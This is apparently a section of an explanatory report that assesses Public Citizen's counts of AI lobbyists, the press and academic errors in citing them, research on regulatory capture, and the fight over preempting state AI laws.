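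Total lobbying spending is a better guide to AI lobbying when a company's whole business is AI. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to nearly $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's reached $3.1 million in 2025, more than four times its 2024 total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. These totals don't include political donations, which can be much larger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump, Bloomberg Government reported.

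The growth continued in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024. Roughly half of that came in the first nine months of 2026, about as much as the Chamber of Commerce spent in the last three months of 2023.

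## How were the findings used in debates over industry influence?

Public Citizen used its figures to warn that companies were about to write their own rules. In the report's press release, the group's president, Robert Weissman, described "corporate lobbyists running amok in the halls of Congress". Tanglis said that companies with billions of dollars at stake appeared to be dominating the discussion of AI on Capitol Hill, which he compared to putting a fox "in charge of designing henhouse security".

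The report itself is milder, with Cheng and Tanglis concluding that corporate interests are "likely having a disproportionate influence" on future AI law. They ask only that the government stay wary of corporate lobbying and listen to people who represent the public as well. Even "likely" goes beyond their data, since the filings don't record what clients asked for or got. The report also gives no corporate share for lobbying on other subjects, so readers can't tell whether 85 percent is high for lobbying in Washington.

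### Press coverage

The Hill made the most mistakes with the numbers. It printed 3,140 hirings instead of 3,410 and said the number of clients grew by 120 percent instead of 108 percent. It also dated the rise in hirings from 2020 instead of 2022 and gave the first-quarter figure for the White House as 322 instead of 323. Readers could have caught the two larger errors from the article's own figures, since a rise from 1,552 to 3,140 is only 102 percent and the article printed both client totals.

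Common Dreams' *What's Scarier Than Unchecked AI?* reported the client growth correctly, but its headline referred to a "swarm" of 3,400 corporate lobbyists, when the corporate share was about 2,900 hirings. The article also called the Chamber of Commerce's 81 lobbyists "new hires", but the count doesn't show whether they were new.

Futurism wrote that the number of lobbyists "immediately went up after the executive order was issued", which quarterly filings can't show. It did note that the 425 lobbyists for advocacy groups could be for or against AI, and that the $957 million OpenSecrets found AI-lobbying groups had spent in 2023 covered all their lobbying, not just AI.

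All three outlets followed Public Citizen's press release in presenting the report's count of hirings as a count of lobbyists. Common Dreams and Futurism did not give the number of individuals, 2,136, so their readers were left with a figure about 60 percent too high. All three correctly reported the main finding, that AI lobbying had more than doubled in a year.

### Citations in research on regulatory capture

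The same confusion appears in the academic literature. In the introduction to *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write that the number of AI lobbyists rose by 120 percent in 2023 and that industry hired 85 percent of them. By Public Citizen's own recount, the number of people rose by about 66 percent. The error doesn't affect their results, which come from 17 interviews they held in January and February 2024, before the report came out.

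They study regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. They use the term only when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Under this definition, heavy lobbying that achieves nothing is not capture, and neither is a bad law that companies had no part in. A count of lobbyists can't establish capture because it doesn't measure policy outcomes.

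The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its influence. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules to hold back competitors, and two doubted that this was happening. One said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The other said that AI developers had yet to make their products profitable, though this reason weakens as their sales grow.

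Wei and colleagues also asked experts how companies exert influence. In 13 interviews, experts described advocacy as important, including private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying. Agenda-setting came up in 15, with examples such as warnings that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China and companies' promotion of their own voluntary safety policies as a model for law. Influence through academia, such as funding research, came up in ten. Much of this activity never appears in lobbying reports. The interview counts show only how often experts raised each channel, not how well it works.

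*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 report once, to support the claim that industry has an "enormous advantage" over other groups in influencing policy through lobbying. The report documents an advantage in numbers but doesn't measure influence.

The researchers' own data come from the written comments that anyone can send when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. They were looking for signs of "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match.

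Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone work this way. Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. But trade groups cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, and the researchers suggest that companies leave the legal arguments to their associations. The businesses' own comments may therefore understate industry's effort.

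Industry was also less dominant among the commenters than among the lobbyists. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, or about 27 percent. Trade groups were a separate, smaller category, so the two together made up at most 53 percent. The comparison with Public Citizen's 85 percent is rough, because submitting a comment costs far less than hiring a lobbyist. Tran and colleagues had also removed thousands of very short comments, most of them from individuals. Including those would have lowered the business share further.

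For a third study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) annotated 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public discussion, and violations or contentious readings of laws on matters such as copyright and privacy. They urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency but state that their study doesn't try to quantify how much of it occurs. The count partly reflects what journalists choose to write about, and 75 of the 100 articles came from Reuters.

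### Do companies want weak rules or their own rules?

In reply to Public Citizen, lobbyists say they mostly explain a difficult technology to people who ask for help. In a September 2024 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Craig Albright, the software trade group's lobbyist, said that on AI his side was "pushing on an open door" in Congress. "They want to be educated," he said.

The same story reports that most AI industry lobbyists were trying to convince Washington that fears of AI were overblown and that the United States didn't need a law like the European Union's. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who works on AI, said that the "constant theme is don't do what the EU has done". Lobbyists who teach lawmakers about AI in this way are also promoting a position, even if they never mention a bill. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described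 something similar at a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange, whose experts mixed useful information with points that suited the company.

Academics told the Associated Press that they couldn't compete with industry. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, compared trying to explaining something to a neighbor in the front row of a heavy metal concert. His colleague Asu Ozdaglar said that universities lacked companies' computing resources. Still, Varun Krovi's AI safety group also used the industry tactic of briefing Congress.

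Other critics have the opposite worry, that large AI companies want regulation and will design it for themselves. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the push for safety rules would sideline US companies that favor more open-source models, which outsiders can download and modify. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big business is "the father of the regulations" and has controlled them from the start. Carney's article from a week earlier, *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation* (2026), disputes the assumption that big business always wants to be left alone.

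Some evidence supports this view. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Debatable* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the company's own policy blueprint in April 2026. The former staffer in the Wei study said large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. But other interviewees thought some companies sincerely wanted safety rules, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

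*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator and accepts that regulated companies can capture one. But it says that in recent decades the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, although large firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage. It argues that the greater risk comes from others threatened by AI, including schools, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, which might press the regulator for protection. Public Citizen's industry table fits that concern rather well, since about 80 percent of the hirings were outside tech.

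Public Citizen's figures can't show which of these accounts is correct. Public Citizen could be right about some clients and Carney about others, and a company might well support a federal safety rule while fighting a tougher one in California.

### The fight over state AI laws

The argument about lobbying soon became part of a fight over federal preemption of state AI laws. The American Prospect's *Big Tech Poised to Win Immunity Shield From State AI Regulation* (2025) reports that the plan for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation first appeared in the 2025 budget bill. A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation that May. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025), the Republican majority entered letters from many state and local business groups and from the Information Technology Industry Council, which ranked sixth in Public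 Citizen's list of clients for 2023. The Democratic minority entered a statement and a letter from Public Citizen, and letters from associations of state attorneys general and state legislatures.

Small companies also supported the moratorium. A group of startup founders wrote that more than 600 state AI bills had been proposed in 2025 and that a patchwork of 50 different laws would "break" companies like theirs. Engine, a nonprofit that speaks for startups, said that startups already faced costs of $15,000 to $60,000 each time states added or changed a privacy law, while a young startup might have about $50,000 a month to work with. These figures come from an advocate and concern privacy, but they give small companies a reason to want preemption that is unrelated to protecting the AI giants.

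The founders wanted the moratorium to be a "reset", after which Congress would quickly write national standards. Public Citizen didn't believe the standards would follow. J.B. Branch, its advocate on large technology companies, told the House Financial Services Committee in December 2025 that supporters of preemption had offered no meaningful alternative and would remove working safeguards without replacing them. His written testimony, *From Principles to Policy* (Branch, 2025), called for a federal law that sets a minimum standard and lets states go further.

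By then preemption had failed twice in Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Republicans then tried to add similar language to the annual defense bill, but dropped it in early December after opposition from both parties. Branch also warned about a leaked draft executive order that would have the Justice Department challenge state AI laws in court. President Trump signed an order against state AI regulation on 11 December, the day after Branch's testimony.

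Branch called these efforts a Republican strategy backed by Big Tech's political spending. He cited $764.5 million that large technology and electronics companies and their leaders had spent on politics in 2024 and 2025, more than three quarters of it on Republicans. The total is a poor measure of what the AI industry spent on preemption, because Elon Musk alone accounted for 46 percent and had many reasons to spend money on that election.

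Public Citizen's follow-up report came out two months after the order. In it, Tanglis and O'Grady cite the 2024 report only as an earlier study with a slightly different method, and base their argument on the newer counts. They want sector-specific rules and an end to blanket preemption, and they want Congress to reject "deregulatory sandboxes", which let companies test products under relaxed rules. They also ask for more technical expertise at the regulators, protection for workers, children and communities, and no public bailouts for speculative AI investments. In the press release, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, O'Grady also called for stronger enforcement.

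The executive order left the dispute open because a president can't repeal state laws, and preempting them by statute requires an act of Congress. In April 2026 Congress was still weighing whether and how to regulate AI, according to Chalfant. Meanwhile, state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI measures in 2025, and California and New York had passed transparency requirements for large AI companies, as Moore reported. The industry was also spending on elections. Affiliates of Leading the Future, a political committee with $125 million and a large contribution from OpenAI's president, spent against candidates including Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill.

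### Did the lobbying work?

Tanglis and O'Grady go much further than the 2024 report did. Cheng and Tanglis wrote in that report that corporate influence was "likely", while Tanglis and O'Grady write in the follow-up that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". The best evidence for this claim comes from the Associated Press, which reported in 2024 that lawmakers and lobbyists called the industry's campaign successful and pointed to the lack of legislation. Their accounts are stronger evidence than the number of lobbyists, though lobbyists have an interest in telling clients that their work is effective.

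The timing fits the claim less well, because Congress also passed no major AI regulation from 2020 to 2022, when the number of AI lobbyists was flat and well under half its 2025 level. The surge can't have caused that earlier inaction, although it may have helped prolong it once ChatGPT had put AI on the agenda. Branch, Public Citizen's own witness, supplied another explanation by calling the congressional process "polarized and paralyzed". Such a Congress would probably have struggled to pass an AI law even without the extra lobbyists.

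Research on federal agencies also gives reason for caution. Tran and colleagues describe later studies that found businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. But they also describe Alexander Love's study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. According to Love, they do this to build a record that will stand up in court. Lobbying is more private than commenting, but the result shows that an agency can consider an organization's views and still reject them.

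The moratorium's defeat is the strongest evidence against the idea that having many lobbyists leads to policy wins. In 2025 Public Citizen counted more AI lobbyists than ever before, with corporate interests accounting for 82 percent of hirings, yet the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. Some of those lobbyists may have had no position on it or even opposed it. The margin also understates the moratorium's support. At most one senator voted to keep it, so nearly all of its supporters must have voted to remove it once it was clearly lost. Senator Ted Cruz, who had pushed for it, said that September that it was "not at all dead".

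A defender of Public Citizen's claim could reply that lobbyists are better at stopping bills than at passing them. This is plausible because a bill has to get through many stages in Congress and can fail at any of them. It would explain how the industry could hold off federal regulation but fail to get the moratorium. It also makes the claim difficult to test, since the failure of any bill lobbyists opposed would look like evidence of their influence, while the failure of a bill they wanted wouldn't count against it.

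The December order gave supporters of preemption part of what Congress had refused. The day before Trump signed it, Bruce Mehlman, whose firm is a leading AI lobbyist, joined technology executives at a televised meeting with him, according to Bloomberg Government. The executives and lobbyists there successfully pressed for more exports of AI chips and tools. The meeting is evidence that they had access to Trump, but not that they persuaded him to issue the order. If a few well-connected people did persuade him, the thousands of other lobbyists in Public Citizen's count may have had little to do with it.
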